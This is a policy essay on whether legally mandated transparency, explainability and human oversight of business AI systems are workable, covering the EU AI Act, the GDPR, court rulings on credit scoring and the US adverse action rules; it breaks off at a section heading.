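# Are mandatory transparency, explainability and human oversight workable for the AI systems businesses use?

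## What the requirements ask for and which systems they cover

Transparency, explainability and human oversight requirements are legal duties on organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI). They require a business to disclose information about an AI system, give reasons for its outputs, or keep a person able to overrule it. The European Union has the broadest set, in its AI Act of 2024 and in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the privacy law that has applied since 2018. American lenders have long had to tell rejected applicants why they were turned down, and some US states have added rules of their own. Lawyers, computer scientists, companies and consumer groups disagree about whether businesses can comply with these duties and whether compliance benefits anyone.

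How much an explanation matters depends largely on what the system is used for. Suppose a bank refuses a loan because a model trained on its past borrowers gave the applicant too low a score. A supermarket chain uses the same technique, adding together the results of a few hundred decision trees, to predict how many crates of oranges a warehouse will need on Thursday. The loan applicant has good reason to ask for an explanation, because the bank's file may include someone else's debt, and a clerk who reopens the file can correct the mistake. Nobody has a comparable claim to an explanation of the orange forecast. The chain knows by Friday how far off it was, and a planner who had studied every tree's contribution would probably not have ordered any better. In its overview *AI Act*, the European Commission lists credit scoring for loans as a high-risk use of AI, but considers that most AI systems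 pose limited or no risk.

### Five jobs under three names

A transparency requirement is a legal duty to disclose something about an AI system to its users, the people it affects, regulators or the public. Explainability is the degree to which someone can state the reasons for an output in terms a person can understand. Human oversight means arrangements that let a competent person monitor the system, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. Arguments about whether these requirements are workable often go wrong because the three terms cover at least five tasks that differ greatly in difficulty.

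The bank discloses its use of the model by telling customers on the application form that software will score them. This costs almost nothing and requires no understanding of the model. The bank documents the model by recording, for its staff and its regulator, how accurate the model is and for which customers it does badly. It explains a single decision when it tells one applicant why her application failed. Good documentation does not supply that explanation, because an average error rate doesn't show why she was refused. Human oversight can mean approving decisions, as a loan officer does when she must sign each refusal before it goes out, or supervising a system that makes decisions without her, as a manager does when she watches the weekly refusal rate, reverses odd cases and can switch the model off.

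The line between approving and supervising matters most for the law. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) draws it with a causal test, which asks whether the output could take effect if the person did nothing. If it could not, the person is a "gate", which engineers call a human in the loop. If it could, but the person can prevent or change it, the person is a "switch", or a human on the loop. An older scale of automation levels places a computer that acts once a human approves just one step below a computer that gives the human a short time to veto. Baum and Laux see a difference in kind, because an inattentive human stops every output under the first arrangement and none under the second.

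A switch need not work in real time, either. Someone can review the logs each week and correct how the system behaves from then on, or set limits before it runs. Baum and Laux give the example of a car's automatic emergency brake, which acts too fast for a driver to veto, but a person can adjust its sensitivity beforehand.

Neither position guarantees a useful check. An officer who has to sign four hundred refusals before lunch may never change one of them. This is nominal review, meaning human review that is formally in place but unlikely to change the outcome. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's output, can affect both the signing officer and the supervising manager. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which grew out of a seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, therefore defines effective oversight by its results, as oversight that "reduces occurrence and severity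 of harms", including harms that the human intervention itself introduces.

### Why some models are opaque

An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can directly follow how it reaches its output. For example, a lender might add four points for each year in the applicant's current job and one point for each thousand euros of yearly income, subtract 15 for each missed payment, and lend to applicants who score 50 or more. An applicant with three years in the job, €40,000 in income and one missed payment scores 12 + 40 − 15 = 37 and is refused. Anyone with the formula can see that without the missed payment she would have scored 52 and got the loan.

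A neural network offers no such view. It multiplies the inputs by learned numbers, adds up the results, passes them through a simple non-linear function and repeats this over many layers, using millions of learned numbers or far more. An engineer with access can print out all these numbers, but no single one stands for "missed payments". The effect of a missed payment is spread over the whole network and changes with the applicant's other details. This opacity is therefore a separate problem from trade secrecy, which a court order can lift. *Get Your Act Together* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023) contrasts neural networks with the expert systems of early AI, whose chains of symbolic rules people could follow step by step.

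A business can explain an opaque model's output with a post-hoc method, a separate method that produces an explanation after the fact without making the model itself readable. Many of these methods don't look inside the model. They change an input, observe how the output changes, and report which inputs mattered most or what smallest change would have turned a refusal into an approval. It is uncertain how faithful these explanations are, meaning how accurately they reflect what produced the output. The points formula's calculation is its explanation, but Gyevnar and colleagues warn that a post-hoc method may distort the causes at work inside the model. Different methods applied to the same data can also give very different explanations.

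The obvious remedy is to require interpretable models, but Schnurr (2025) argues in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* that simpler models are typically less accurate because they cannot capture the complex patterns that opaque ones can. (Schnurr wrote for CERRE, a think tank on regulation, in a project whose supporters included Amazon and Microsoft.) The loss of accuracy will vary with the task. Someone would also still have to explain an interpretable model in words, because, as Gyevnar and colleagues point out, a list of weights will likely mean nothing to a layperson.

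The same paper cautions against reading legal transparency as an engineering specification. Computer scientists tend to treat transparency as a property of an algorithm, while lawyers have mostly treated it as a way to hold someone accountable. An engineer can therefore think a rule is impossible to meet because they take it to require a readable network, when its text requires less.

### The AI Act: who owes what to whom

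The AI Act sets its heaviest duties for high-risk systems. These are systems used for the sensitive purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams or rating borrowers, or built into certain regulated products, such as surgical robots. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it professionally. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes providers as responsible for design and deployers for organisation. The dates below follow the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* and reflect the postponement of July 2026. In the GDPR rows, the controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data.

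| Provision | Who owes the duty | To whom | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13: information | Provider | Deployer | 2 December 2027 (Annex III uses); 2 August 2028 (products) |
| AI Act, Article 14: design for oversight | Provider | Deployer and its overseers | Same dates |
| AI Act, Article 26: conduct of use | Deployer | Workers, people subject to decisions, provider, authorities | Same dates |
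| AI Act, Article 50: disclosure | Provider or deployer | People who meet the system or its output | 2 August 2026; marking by generative systems already on sale, 2 December 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86: explanation | Deployer | Person whom the decision affects | 2 August 2026 |
| GDPR, Article 15: access | Controller | Person whose data it holds | 25 May 2018 |
| GDPR, Article 22: automated decisions | Controller | Person subject to the decision | 25 May 2018 |

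Article 13 governs what a provider tells its business customer. Its main requirement, according to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, is that a high-risk system be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. Instructions for use must give the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances that could create risks, and the oversight measures. The items closest to explanation are qualified, since a provider must describe the system's capacity to supply information relevant to explaining its output only "where applicable", and its performance for particular groups only "when appropriate".

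The article does not oblige a provider to choose an interpretable model. Schnurr concludes that good information about a system's capabilities and limits can generally satisfy the requirement that deployers be able to interpret its outputs, and would reserve interpretable models or post-hoc methods for fields that turn out to need them. This lenient reading relies more on the article's qualifiers than on its unqualified opening sentence. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes a middle course, in which deployers receive a short card with each explanation that states the explanation's limitations.

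Article 14 is the main provision on human oversight. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the overseer must be able to:

1. understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and deal with anomalies;
2. remain aware of automation bias;
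3. interpret the output correctly, with the tools and methods available;
4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar.

All five apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". The measures must also match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Providers need to build them into the system only "when technically feasible", and may specify other measures for the deployer to carry out. So the lawmakers anticipated the complaint that some forms of oversight are impossible for some systems, but the flexibility leaves providers less certain of what they must do. A provider of recruitment software, for example, cannot learn from the article how well a recruiter must understand a ranking, or how much time she needs with it. Technical standards should eventually provide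 this detail. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) identifies the draft for this part of the Act as prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and oversight.

None of the five abilities involves approving every output. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) says the article requires that a human be able to override the system, not that a human be present. In Baum and Laux's terms, the article calls for a working switch, with a person who is prepared and equipped to intervene. Article 14 requires human confirmation before action in only one case. Where a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Even that rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum if the law considers it disproportionate. Critics are right that no human could approve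 thousands of outputs a second, but Article 14 does not generally require it.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26* text, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and support them. Authority may be the hardest of these to provide, since a reviewer whose manager treats each override as a mistake has little of it, whatever her job description says. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. When a system with an Annex III use makes or helps to make decisions about people, the deployer must tell them.

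Article 50 also applies to systems outside the high-risk list. According to the European Commission's summary, providers must make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system and must put machine-readable marks on generated content, while deployers must disclose deepfakes and some other uses. These are only disclosure duties and do not require anyone to explain an output.

### Rights of the person affected

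The GDPR applies to personal data whatever the technology, so it can cover a refusal from the points formula above as well as one from a neural network. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the person consents, the decision is necessary for a contract or a law authorises it. A business that relies on consent or contract must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

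Article 15 also entitles people, on request, to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Scholars argued for years over whether that meant an explanation of one's own case, partly because the phrase "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in Recital 71, part of the law's non-binding preamble. The EU's Court of Justice largely settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) recounts how a woman failed an automated credit check for a phone contract and the company withheld its reasons, citing trade secrets among other defences. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used to produce her result. European data protection authorities had already advised that such explanations did not need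 complex mathematics.

The word "solely" weakens Article 22. How far the article covers decisions that are largely but not wholly automated remains debatable, according to *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025). The Court has narrowed this gap for credit scores, which can count as decisions in their own right. But the wording still gives businesses a reason to place a person between the model and the customer, and the cheapest option is someone who approves whatever the model produces. Baum and Laux observe that lawyers widely read Article 22 as requiring a person to approve each decision before it takes effect. Strictly, a business can skip that step if an exception applies and it offers human review afterwards to those who ask.

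Article 86 of the AI Act covers some of the decisions that the word "solely" excludes. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, even if a human makes that decision. The system must belong to an Annex III use other than critical infrastructure, and the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give that person what the European Commission's *Article 86* page calls "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, which is why AlgoSoc, in an opinion piece, expects it to remain secondary to the GDPR. Article 86 has applied since August 2026, but the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk begin only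 in December 2027, and it is doubtful how much anyone can use the right before then.

How hard the duty is to meet will depend on what counts as a "main element". On a narrow reading, a bank could name the score, the threshold and the two or three facts that weighed most, without explaining the network's inner workings. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, wants the explanation to cover the specific data used and how the system turned them into the outcome, with enough other information for the person to recognise a breach of the Act and complain to an authority. A deployer with an opaque model can meet the narrow reading with records it probably keeps anyway, but for BEUC's version it would need a faithful account of how the model behaved in that one case.

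### What would make a duty workable

A duty is workable only if a business can meet it with existing technology and at a bearable cost, and if compliance changes outcomes. Schnurr proposes a similar check before regulators prescribe any explanation method, weighing its feasibility, its trade-offs and its effect on the risk in question. A duty can meet one of these conditions and fail another. Any company can publish a notice, but it won't change outcomes if nobody reads it. A faithful account of a very large model's reasoning might be very valuable but impossible to produce.

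To judge whether a requirement is technically feasible, we have to read its text precisely, because "explain the decision" may mean listing the main factors or reconstructing a computation. Besides creating paperwork, the requirements can reduce accuracy, slow decisions, add reviewers' wages, and reveal information that helps people game the system.

Outcomes are the hardest to measure. Explanations can be judged by whether people who receive them find errors, contest decisions successfully or learn what to change. Edwards and Veale, whose work Gyevnar and colleagues discuss, warned of an "illusion of a legal right", in which poor automated decisions become acceptable because they come with some explanation. Oversight can be judged by comparing the errors the system makes alone with those it and its human reviewer make together. Override rates are a poor substitute, because a reviewer who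 changes one decision in a thousand may be overseeing an excellent model or may have stopped reading. Only a check of the decisions she let through can show which is true.

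## The arguments for and against general requirements

Some critics of general transparency and oversight requirements think businesses cannot comply with them, others think businesses can comply easily without making anyone safer, and others think most software never needed explaining. Defenders reply that someone refused a loan or a job cannot challenge the decision without reasons and a person who is accountable for it. These positions rest on different premises, so evidence against one may not weaken the others.

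### Whether anyone could comply

The argument that explainability requirements are impossible to meet begins with what an explanation would have to contain. In 2015 Google's photo software labelled two young Black people as gorillas. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, imagines Google explaining that features of the picture correlated highly with training images of gorillas. That explanation would be true but would satisfy nobody, because people want to know which features of this particular picture produced the label and whether those features justified it.

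Critics also argue that nobody can supply reasons of that kind for a large model, because its inner workings are unreadable. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* concludes that people who ask for an explanation want something "difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems", and recommends judging such systems by their outcomes instead. Even Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, concedes that proper explanations of opaque systems are not yet available.

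A similar argument concerns human oversight. An overseer has to notice a mistake before it does harm and, in at least some cases, judge better than the system. No one can notice in time what a trading program does in a millisecond, and a person who corrects a system that outperforms her may well make things worse. Holzinger, Zatloukal and Müller (2025), in *Is human oversight to AI systems still possible?*, question whether meaningful oversight remains feasible as systems become more complex, opaque and autonomous.

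Lawyers can answer that legal transparency requirements were never engineering instructions, and that on Schnurr's lenient reading, Article 13 of the AI Act does not generally require a readable model. An overseer also does not always have to outperform the system. A hospital director who could not perform a heart bypass can still notice that one surgeon's patients die unusually often, and stop the operations.

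Supervision by results works only if the results arrive soon and the organisation can tolerate the harm done in the meantime. *AI Agents Under EU Law* accepts review after the fact as one form of oversight, but not as the only one where an action is irreversible and the remaining risk is unacceptable. It gives payments and emails to outsiders as examples of actions that may need more than later review. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) likewise treats real-time supervision as potentially the most consequential kind, because the operator can still step in before the output takes effect. The lawyers' answer has another drawback, because an explanation that has to contain less is easier to give but less useful to a rejected applicant.

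### Keeping opaque systems away from high-stakes decisions

Robbins draws a different conclusion from the same difficulty: "Any decision requiring an explanation should not be made by machine learning". Businesses could still automate such decisions, but only with rules people have written in advance. On this view, a lender that cannot explain its model should not be exempt, just as a carmaker that cannot build adequate brakes for a heavy car should not be allowed to sell it without them.

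A complete ban on opaque systems would sacrifice any accuracy they would have added, so Buijsman thinks it too strict. He proposes instead keeping the system's output separate from the final decision. He describes a health insurer whose software automatically pays claims that score high enough. An employee evaluates every other claim without the software's help. The employee can therefore give reasons for each rejection, and nobody needs to contest an approval. In another example, software helps doctors who suspect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, by suggesting which tests to run next. The doctors can explain their diagnosis entirely from the test results.

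This works best when the business can approve one person without refusing another. It is harder for an employer with 20 interview slots and 500 applicants, because a human reader can't offer a slot the software has already filled. Even at the insurer, an opaque score could send one group's claims to the slower queue more often than another's, and the employees' careful explanations would not reveal it.

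### What business associations object to

The business associations' papers from 2025 and 2026 make a more practical complaint than the philosophers do. *AI omnibus* (2026), by DIGITALEUROPE, the trade association for Europe's digital industry, says that compliance with the high-risk duties "is not realistically possible". It blames missing technical standards, late official guidance and the absence of working enforcement authorities in several countries, none of which has to do with the opacity of neural networks.

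Khubbeeva and Pühl (2026), writing for the German industry federation BDI, want transparency rules to be "realistic, technically feasible and proportionate". They point out that deployers may have to disclose generated content before tools for marking it are available. They also object to consumer-style notices between businesses, since contracts and technical documentation already describe what an industrial buyer is getting. DIGITALEUROPE's *Omnibus joint industry letter* (2026) adds that manufacturers of machinery and medical devices would have to prove compliance twice, under product safety law and under the AI Act.

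American associations have similar concerns about California's rules on automated decisions. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, called them "inflexible" and "a step in the wrong direction". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned in its *Public comment on CCPA updates, cyber, risk, ADMT, and insurance regulations* that the rules would duplicate several existing efforts in the state. It also complained that a separate draft rule on location data would cover "low risk activities such as providing discounts".

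These groups have an obvious interest in delay, but anyone could check their complaint that the standards were missing, and the EU did postpone its high-risk duties. Once the standards are published, that complaint will no longer apply, and a company that still cannot comply will have to say which duty it finds impossible and why.

### Oversight as false comfort

Ben Green, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, has the opposite worry, that organisations can comply with oversight rules without protecting anyone. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee the algorithms government agencies use. Green argues that people cannot provide the oversight these policies depend on, and that requiring it also does harm, because it makes flawed systems look acceptable and lets agencies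 and vendors escape blame when something goes wrong.

Suppose a city wants to buy software that wrongly flags one benefit claimant in five as a fraudster. The city could hardly defend letting the software cut off payments by itself. If a caseworker has to confirm each flag, the city can call the software decision support and buy it. When a family wrongly loses its benefits, the vendor can say the software only made a suggestion, and the city can say the caseworker agreed. *AI Agents Under EU Law* reports a similar concern from Fink's legal analysis of Article 14, that the overseer may become a "liability sponge" who absorbs responsibility for failures she could not realistically have prevented.

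Green's examples come mainly from government, but his reasoning also applies to companies whose reviewers work under the same pressure. According to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), he made this point about Gmail's spam protection, where human overseers have many cases and little time, and may be poor judges of whether to ban an account.

His remedy shifts the burden from the reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed oversight will work. The public would then review the justification and approve or reject it. A company cannot easily put its recruitment software to a public vote, but a regulator could ask the company for the same evidence.

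In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) use the term, by analogy with greenwashing, for the way companies and commentators advertise human involvement to put a system in the best possible light without disclosing its drawbacks. Their main target is the phrase "human in the loop". An operator who steers a robot remotely is part of a loop, since sensor readings travel to her and her commands travel back. In a loan office, by contrast, the process runs one way, from data to decision. A customer can't learn from the phrase what the loan clerk sees, when she can step in or whether she ever changes anything.

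Wilson and colleagues note that the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which the Commission later withdrew, gave companies a reason to claim human involvement because it excluded systems in which a human played a role. They suggest asking whether the person helps to train the system or takes part in its decisions, what effect the person should have, and what evidence there is of that effect. If the person takes part in decisions with no evident effect, they call it likely humanwashing. That may be harsh on a firm that hired its reviewers last month and has no results yet, but it is fair to ask the firm for evidence after a year.

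Baum and Laux give the best reply to Green. Article 14 requires people to oversee high-risk systems effectively, so a company whose reviewers approve everything they see has not complied. A supervisor who can intervene may even protect people better than the formal sign-off that the GDPR's wording encourages. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, the Commission's draft guidelines similarly bar a provider from taking its system out of the high-risk class by adding a person who cannot overturn the output.

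This makes nominal review unlawful, but somebody still has to detect it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* warns that regulators are no better able than clients to verify whether an overseer can really intervene. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* adds that Article 14 gives little information on what makes oversight effective. Green's criticism therefore largely holds until regulators demand the kind of evidence his own proposal calls for.

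### How disclosure could discourage explainability

A requirement can also change what companies choose to build. Lambin and Raizonville (2022), in *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits*, model a company whose algorithm may do something harmful, such as overcharging customers, without its owner's knowledge. A regulator audits some companies and fines those it catches. The company chooses how explainable to make the algorithm (*x*) and how likely it is to behave properly (*p*), so as to minimise

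*C*(*x*) + Ψ(*x*, *p*) + (1 − *p*) · *m* · *η*(*x*) · *F*.

*C* is the cost of making the algorithm more or less explainable than it would otherwise be, and Ψ is the cost of the company's own checks. The last term is the expected fine, which is the product of the probability of misconduct (1 − *p*), the probability of an audit (*m*), the probability that the audit finds the misconduct (*η*) and the size of the fine (*F*). More explainability makes the company's own checks cheaper, but it may also raise *η*, because the auditor can read the algorithm too.

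A company might face a 10% chance of misconduct, a 20% chance of an audit and a €10 million fine. If audits find half of all misconduct, the expected fine is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 × €10 million, or €100,000. If a more explainable algorithm raises the detection rate to 90%, the expected fine rises to €180,000. Unless the company also uses its better understanding of the algorithm to reduce misconduct, the change pays only if it saves more on internal checks than the extra €80,000 in expected fines plus the cost of the engineering. Otherwise the company does better to leave the algorithm opaque, or even to obscure it further.

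Under mandatory disclosure, the regulator sees how explainable each algorithm is before deciding whom to audit. It may trust companies with explainable algorithms and audit them less, which rewards investment in explainability. Or it may audit them more, because those audits are more likely to succeed. Lambin and Raizonville call this "regulatory opportunism", and where it is strong enough, mandatory disclosure reduces investment in explainability. Where explainability makes no difference to the auditor's success, disclosure always increases this investment.

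This result is theoretical, so it shows that the effect can occur but not how often it does. It concerns telling a regulator how explainable a system is, so it has little bearing on a chatbot notice or a bank's letter to an applicant. Lambin and Raizonville suggest considering either no audits or a minimum standard of explainability where audits backfire. A minimum standard seems better for high-stakes uses because it limits how opaque a company can make its system. Article 13 could serve as one, though its qualifiers weaken it.

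### Whether reasons matter at all

Robbins has a more basic objection, that the need for an explanation depends on the harm a decision might do, not on who or what makes it. He expects his daughter to explain herself when she hits her brother, but he doesn't mind if she suddenly starts dancing and cannot say why. He thinks it would be absurd to demand that children be explainable in general, and equally misguided to demand this of AI.

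Many uses of AI do little harm on this test. One of Robbins's examples is software that listens to emergency calls and alerts the operator to voice patterns associated with cardiac arrest. If the software misses a case, he argues, the caller is no worse off than without it, so we should judge it by its accuracy. He concedes in a footnote that operators might come to assume that no alert means no heart attack. How much harm a system can do therefore depends partly on how people come to use it.

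The AI Act largely reflects the point about stakes by reserving its heaviest duties for high-risk systems. Robbins anticipated such qualifications and thinks a law that specifies which decisions need explaining no longer has anything to do with AI. Article 86 of the Act only partly fits that description, since a loan officer who refuses someone on a hunch, without using a high-risk system, owes no explanation under it.

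Robbins argues that for decisions that do need reasons, explainable machine learning is either useless for control or unnecessary. An explanation helps a person control a system only if she can tell acceptable considerations from unacceptable ones. But if she already knows which considerations are acceptable, she can write them into an ordinary program and doesn't need machine learning.

The second step is weak. A lender may know that income and missed payments are proper considerations without knowing whether a missed payment should lower an applicant's score by 15 points or 40, and past data can help it decide. It could learn the weights with an interpretable model, which the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin recommends for high-stakes decisions. People can also recognise an improper reason, such as the applicant's height, without a complete list of proper ones. Robbins is concerned with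 explanations for whoever uses the system, but applicants can use them too. An applicant who learns that the bank counted someone else's debt against her can correct the file without knowing how lending decisions should be made. Robbins acknowledges this use of explanations in a note but treats it as a separate goal.

Other philosophers hold that reliability is enough even when the stakes are high, a view that has been especially influential in medicine. Buijsman discusses two versions of it. Durán and Jongsma argue that people may trust a system's results if a reliable process produced them. They judge reliability by expert knowledge as well as test scores, so a program that rated criminality from faces would not count as reliable even if it scored well. Krishnan argues that a company can find discrimination by comparing outcomes across groups, even if it cannot interpret the model.

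Buijsman accepts their standard but disputes that accurate software meets it. People may ignore good advice or follow bad advice, so the final decisions can be worse than one would expect from the software's accuracy. The remaining mistakes are also harder to find and correct when the software gives no reasons. He admits that if an opaque system still produces better decisions despite these problems, there is no objection to it based on outcomes. Much of the dispute therefore depends on measuring whether opaque systems lead to better decisions.

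### Why defenders call the duties necessary

Defenders of general requirements argue that people need them to protect themselves. A person can contest a decision only if she knows the reasons for it, a regulator can enforce a rule only if it can detect breaches, and someone has to answer for any harm. The EU's expert group on AI drew on similar ideas in its 2019 guidelines for trustworthy AI, which the AI Act's preamble acknowledges. In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* sets out the group's reasoning on oversight. AI should support people's thinking without controlling them, and people should remain "the final arbiter on how these systems are used", even where a system's abilities exceed theirs, because only people understand the wider context.

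The claim about context could become less true as systems improve. Accountability is a more durable reason, because a company can pay compensation and a manager can lose her job no matter how capable the software is.

Some of the philosophical arguments do not depend on better outcomes either. Vredenburgh, whom Buijsman discusses, holds that people have a right to speak up for their own interests, and that to do so they must know how to get the result they want and how to challenge a mistake. Lazar argues that those who use AI to exercise power over others owe them a justification, even if the results are excellent. Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, treats explainability as a prima facie duty, which holds unless a more important consideration overrides it. Explainability gives the people subject to decisions good grounds for trust and helps those who make the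 decisions to think for themselves. Because the duty can be overridden, it can allow an exception where an opaque system would save lives.

A critic might respond that information about the system as a whole, such as its purpose, error rates and known biases, is enough. Buijsman agrees that this would help people protest against the use of a system, but says it would not help them challenge a decision in their own case.

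Civil society groups have concentrated on keeping evidence available to regulators. Under the AI Act, a provider can decide that its system is not high-risk even though the Act lists its use as high-risk, but must then register the system in an EU database. In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping this duty, as DIGITALEUROPE and BDI wanted. In EDRi's *AI Omnibus* (2026), the European digital rights network and other signatories, 60 in all, objected that the change would weaken enforcement while offering companies "negligible benefits". Their letter, also published in the European Disability Forum's *A call to EU legislators*, says that registration keeps providers from circumventing the Act's core obligations. Access Now's copy, *A call to EU legislators*, warns that without registration the Act could become "optional self-regulation".

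Lawmakers eventually kept the duty, but AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* objects that providers will have to publish less. EDRi's *Safeguard the AI Act* (2026) had already criticised plans to let providers leave out the countries where a system is on sale and their reason for exempting themselves. Liberties' *Digital Omnibus Simplification Must Not Be Tool for Deregulation* (2025) called on lawmakers to uphold Article 50, on disclosure to the public. Most of this dispute is about registers, notices and deadlines, which companies can manage without understanding a neural network.

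### What each position predicts

All four positions allow for exceptions, and most people who hold them would accept a requirement to tell customers when they are talking to a machine. They disagree about what the more demanding duties would achieve.

| Position | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The duties are unrealistic | Language models' accounts of their own reasoning will often be unfaithful. People will fail to keep up with fraud screening, automated trading and AI agents. | Explanations that pass tests of faithfulness, or supervisors who stop fast systems before serious harm |
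| The duties are inadequate | Recruiters, doctors and insurance reviewers will let many of the system's errors through, and companies will cite their presence as a safeguard. | Reviewers who correct more errors than they introduce, under ordinary working conditions |
| Reasons are often irrelevant | Explanations will add little to demand forecasts, maintenance alerts and office tools. Error rates will be a better guide. | Explanations that expose serious faults which performance tests missed |
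| The duties are necessary | Borrowers and patients who receive specific reasons will find mistakes and get them corrected. Without reasons or records, similar mistakes will persist. | People who receive reasons but correct no more mistakes than those who don't |

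## Credit scoring: giving reasons for a refusal

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, which makes lending the longest-running test of mandatory explanation. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit or worsens its terms must send an adverse action notice that gives the main reasons or explains how to get them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the reasons to be specific, so a lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score.

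The duty is otherwise modest. The regulation's official commentary does not require a lender to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and it discourages listing more than four reasons. A bank can therefore cite insufficient income without revealing what income would have been enough. JD Supra's *Creditors Using AI Underwriting Must Provide Specific Reasons for Adverse Action* reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal consumer finance regulator, justified the duty on the grounds that having to give reasons makes it harder for lenders to discriminate and helps applicants correct mistakes or improve their credit standing.

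Many lenders use a sample form that lists 23 reasons for refusal and one open-ended option, according to the National Law Review's *CFPB Issues Guidance on Credit Denials by Lenders Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023). A machine learning model can rely on facts that the form doesn't list. The CFPB told lenders in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) not to tick a sample reason that was inaccurate. If a model refused someone because of her profession, for example, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an acceptable reason to give.

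An earlier circular had gone further, saying that lenders could not use a complex algorithm at all if it left them unable to give "the specific and accurate reasons for adverse actions" (ABA Banking Journal, 2022). This is close to Robbins's view that a business should not use machine learning for decisions it has to explain, except that the CFPB thought some complex models could meet this requirement. The agency withdrew both circulars in 2025, but the duty to give reasons is in the statute.

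### What European applicants can demand

The European duty is newer and requires more. The first obstacle to applying it was that the company that calculates a credit score is often not the one that refuses the customer. In the SCHUFA case, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in December 2023, a woman in Germany had been refused a loan and asked SCHUFA, a large credit agency, how it had scored her. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but kept the weights secret and argued that the bank had made the decision.

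The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency would have had no duty to explain the score, and the bank would have been unable to explain it. The ruling also makes it harder for a bank to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by adding a clerk who nearly always follows the score, since the agency's calculation can still fall under that article.

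*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, addressed what the agency must then explain. It concerned the woman refused a phone contract costing €10 a month, identified in the judgment as CK. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet, which had assessed her credit, to explain the logic involved. The company went to court, claiming that trade secrecy protected anything beyond what it had already told her.

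It had told her that certain social and demographic facts about her had "equal weighting", and had given her a score that indicated very good credit. Yet the assessment behind the refusal had apparently judged her unable to pay €10 a month. A customer could have understood this explanation and still have learned nothing true about why she was refused.

An Austrian court ruled for CK in October 2019, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough. She sued again. The second court appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value the formula assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced with the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could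 check this information.

The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to a concise account of the procedure and principles applied, which had to let her understand which of her data the company had used and how. It did not adopt the expert's list as the standard. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise or intelligible enough. The court also held that a company cannot refuse to explain a calculation because it is too complex.

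They suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result. The company would also have to explain why the actual assessment differed from the favourable score it had sent her. This second requirement matters more than the point about formulas, because it means an explanation must reflect the actual assessment as well as be readable.

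Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if it would reveal a trade secret. The Court rejected this blanket rule. A company that claims secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the customer may see. A competitor therefore cannot obtain a scoring formula just by applying for credit.

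The procedure depends on officials who can understand a model, and the Austrian court had needed an outside expert for that. It is also slow. More than five years passed between CK's first court victory and the judgment in Luxembourg, and the Austrian court still had to settle her dispute after that. Few people would litigate for that long over a €10 phone contract, although later applicants can start from a much clearer rule.

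### Dividing a score among its causes

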